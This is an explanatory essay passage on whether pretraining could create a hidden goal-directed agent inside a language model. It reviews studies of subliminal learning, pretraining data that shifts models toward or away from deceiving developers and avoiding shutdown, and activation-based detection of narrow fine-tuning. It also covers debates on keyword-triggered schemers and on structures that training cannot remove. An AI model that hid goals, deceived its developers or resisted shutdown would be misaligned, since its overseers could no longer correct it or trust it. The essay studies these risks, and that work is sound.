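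Small differences in text that no reader would notice can also carry dispositions. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment, a teacher model is told to be obsessed with cats and then continues lists of numbers. A second model, the student, trains on those numbers alone. The student sometimes becomes fond of cats too, to the point of starting answers with "Purrfect!", although its training data never mentions cats.

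Cloud's team found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model. Another team later found it in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. Researchers still dispute how general it is. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the paper concentrates on open models.

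Subliminal learning partly supports the objection, because it shows that training that improves a model's predictions of one kind of text can change its behaviour on an unrelated kind, where the training loss doesn't measure the change. But the student's preference came from an instruction that people gave the teacher. The student acquired it by imitating the teacher's output, and nothing in the experiment suggests a separate process with its own goal.

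A small share of pretraining text can also cause a large change in a model's disposition. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. For two of the models, they added machine-written documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, that made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving well in one set and badly in the other.

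Each of the test's 4,174 questions described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned (for example, deceiving a developer or avoiding shutdown). The team generated some questions from articles on AI safety and wrote training documents about similar situations. They generated the rest from textbooks and wrote no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

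| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

With two options, a model that chose at random would score 50%, so the first and third models may have had only a weak preference on the article questions. The fall from 45% to 9% is much clearer evidence than the rise to 51%, especially as it extended to the textbook questions. The difference remained after Tice and colleagues trained the models further to be assistants and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on ordinary web text then scored 34%, and the one trained on text about well-behaved AI scored 9%. Average scores across seven benchmarks of ordinary ability changed much less, falling by at most 4 percentage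 points.

The models in this study learned how a character behaves. The questions described the model as an AI assistant, and the added documents described what AI systems do, so a model that expected AI characters to behave well predicted those documents better. Tice and colleagues define what they measure as the range of behaviour a base model draws on when it has to act as a particular persona. An inner agent's goal would have to persist when the model was predicting a recipe or a medieval chronicle, and acting on it there would raise the loss. The researchers didn't look for such a goal. A learned character can still be dangerous, but its goals come from the text, and training reinforces it because it improves prediction.

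Researchers have also planted hidden triggers in models, which shows that a network can contain one but not that pretraining would create one.

### Traces inside the network

A change that hardly shows in a model's answers may be obvious in its activations, the numbers each layer computes for each token. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The researchers ran both versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the subject, subtracted one version's activations from the other's at each of the first five tokens, and averaged the differences.

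They converted these averages into words in two ways. First, they read off which tokens the difference corresponds to. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on numbers, the tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Second, they added a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it generated text, which exaggerated whatever fine-tuning had changed. When they did this to the same model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a cat café.

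To check that they weren't reading too much into the results, the researchers had GPT-5 work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. Besides the cat model, these included models with false beliefs about baking, models that gave reckless financial advice, and models trained to hide a secret word. With the activation results, GPT-5 was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject as when it could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

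The method needs a copy of the model from before the change. For an agent that formed during pretraining, the nearest equivalent is an earlier checkpoint, but the difference between the two models would also include everything else learned since then. The traces also seem to come from overfitting to training samples that all concern one subject. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces, although in some cases the model also learned the intended behaviour less well. Pretraining text is far more varied than these fine-tuning data sets, so an agent that formed during pretraining might leave no such trace.

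The same experiments offer some support for the argument that training corrects departures. When the researchers removed the bias from a fine-tuned model's activations, the model did worse on the subject it was fine-tuned on and better on unrelated text. The bias had been raising the loss on ordinary text, but training hadn't corrected it because the fine-tuning data contained no ordinary text. When the researchers added some, training mostly removed the bias. However, removing this readable trace doesn't necessarily remove the disposition behind it, and models trained on the mixed data sometimes still learned the disposition.

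### Whether training would build an agent at all

All of the measured departures can be explained without an inner agent. This is weak evidence against one, because an agent that acted very rarely, or only after training, would not show up in these measurements. Commenters on *No, really, it predicts next tokens* therefore mostly argue about whether training would ever produce such an agent.

The post's author argues that gradient descent adds structure only when the structure improves predictions. The keyword agent's machinery improves no predictions while the agent waits for its keyword. The machinery would have to have been useful from the start for some other reason or have formed by chance, and the author finds both implausible.

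The commenter who proposed the keyword replied that a model that predicts scheming people would already have most of the machinery, because it needs something that can work out how to scheme. Only the switch that controls when this machinery runs would have to fail, and a single stray activation could cause that. Image classifiers already misread certain odd inputs, called adversarial examples, though nobody designed them to. If a comparable error turned on the planning machinery at one token in 10⁹, the model would occasionally "go wild", but at one in 10⁵⁰⁰ it never would.

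Nobody in the exchange could say which figure is closer, but the training calculations show which misfire rates training could in principle correct. At a rate of 10⁻⁹, the switch would misfire about 15,600 times in the text used to train Llama 3.1 405B. An ideal learner would need about nine misfires to correct it, though real training might still fail to. Below about 6 × 10⁻¹³, the whole training text would contain too few misfires for even an ideal learner. At 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, the switch would never misfire in training or in use. But a strange kind of prompt could still set off a switch that never misfired in training, just as a keyword absent from the training text could.

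The post's author accepts that a switch could fail in this way, but classifies the result as a character appearing in the wrong context. The planner would pursue whatever goal it had been built to simulate, with no hidden agent behind it. The author also points out that a wrong output is usually a simple mistake rather than a clever one. The author seems right about the origin of the goal, but this is only partly reassuring, because a planner that runs when no document calls for it could do harm wherever its goal came from.

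Another commenter thinks the real danger is the goals of the planning machinery itself. To predict the best move in a chess position, a model has to do something like searching through moves, and knowing how chess players write is no substitute. If an actor playing "John" answers a chess question correctly, the skill is the actor's. Similarly, a model that could write a workable plan for taking over the world must itself be able to plan. Training scores only the output, so it doesn't determine the planner's goals. The commenter compares this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants and produced people who care about reputation, honour and kindness. On this view, a powerful planner has no "goal slot" that each document can fill with a character's aims.

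The author replies that a planner is more useful for prediction if it takes each character's goals, beliefs and abilities as inputs than if it has fixed aims. A permanent goal would add nothing to the predictions, and the model would have to keep it from making them worse. Pretraining also doesn't reward long-term scheming, because the documents are fixed. The author compares the commenter's inference to concluding that a data centre has its own aims because it runs a program that has aims.

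This exchange persuaded the author that the machinery that constructs characters could in principle be goal-directed itself, and that its goal might match good prediction on almost all inputs but differ on a few. The author still considers this unlikely, because a goal confined to the current prediction is simpler than one about the outside world.

The author conceded more about whether an agent could survive once it existed. The keyword commenter imagined a network that performs its calculations in encrypted form, so that any small change to the weights turns the whole result into nonsense. Gradient descent makes only small changes, so it could not remove an unwanted part of such a calculation without ruining the useful part. Nobody expects training to produce encryption like this, but the example shows that local improvements can't repair every structure. The author accepted that an underlying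 goal might persist in a similar structure, but still denied that such a goal would arise.

Commenters on *Inner Misalignment in “Simulator” LLMs* raise the same difficulty about Azazel, the demon who predicts text while waiting for training to end. One objects that gradient descent has to reach a low-loss program by small improvements from a random start, rather than by drawing programs at random and keeping whichever has a low loss. Another doubts that a genius with a secret goal is a simpler program than one that just predicts text. A third gives a 75% chance that training GPT-style models, before fine-tuning, doesn't naturally tend towards goal-directed inner agents, but says that strong evidence is lacking.

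*Deceptive Alignment and Homuncularity*, a December 2023 dialogue between Alex Turner and Oliver Sourbut, separates two claims that these arguments often conflate. Turner agrees that a model can do some planning inside the network without writing it down. But he considers it "basically unsupported" that the model would use this planning for one covert goal that stays roughly the same across situations. He says the argument that a single goal is simpler than many specialised skills is incredibly weak evidence for such a specific conclusion. He finds the comparison with human learning somewhat better, but not enough to raise the probability above a few per cent.

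Sourbut thinks a model probably shares much of its planning machinery between characters, with the context supplying the goal. He suspects that it may be impossible to predict planners without running a similar planner, but admits he has no proof. This shared machinery wouldn't be a permanent schemer, but he adds that later fine-tuning might fix it in one setting, which would bring the model closer to having a goal of its own.

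People who expect training to prevent an inner agent can explain well why an idle goal should not form, but they haven't measured how often planning machinery runs when it shouldn't. They also rely on gradient descent to find the corrections that would lower the loss, and it hasn't corrected the rising entropy of long texts. Their opponents have no example of a pretrained model with a goal that stays the same across unrelated documents, and they haven't shown how small improvements in prediction would lead to one. Evidence that models plan doesn't help their case, because both sides expect planning. A more useful test would be to find the planning machinery in a pretrained model and check whether it represents the same outcome when the model predicts a recipe as when it predicts a court judgment.
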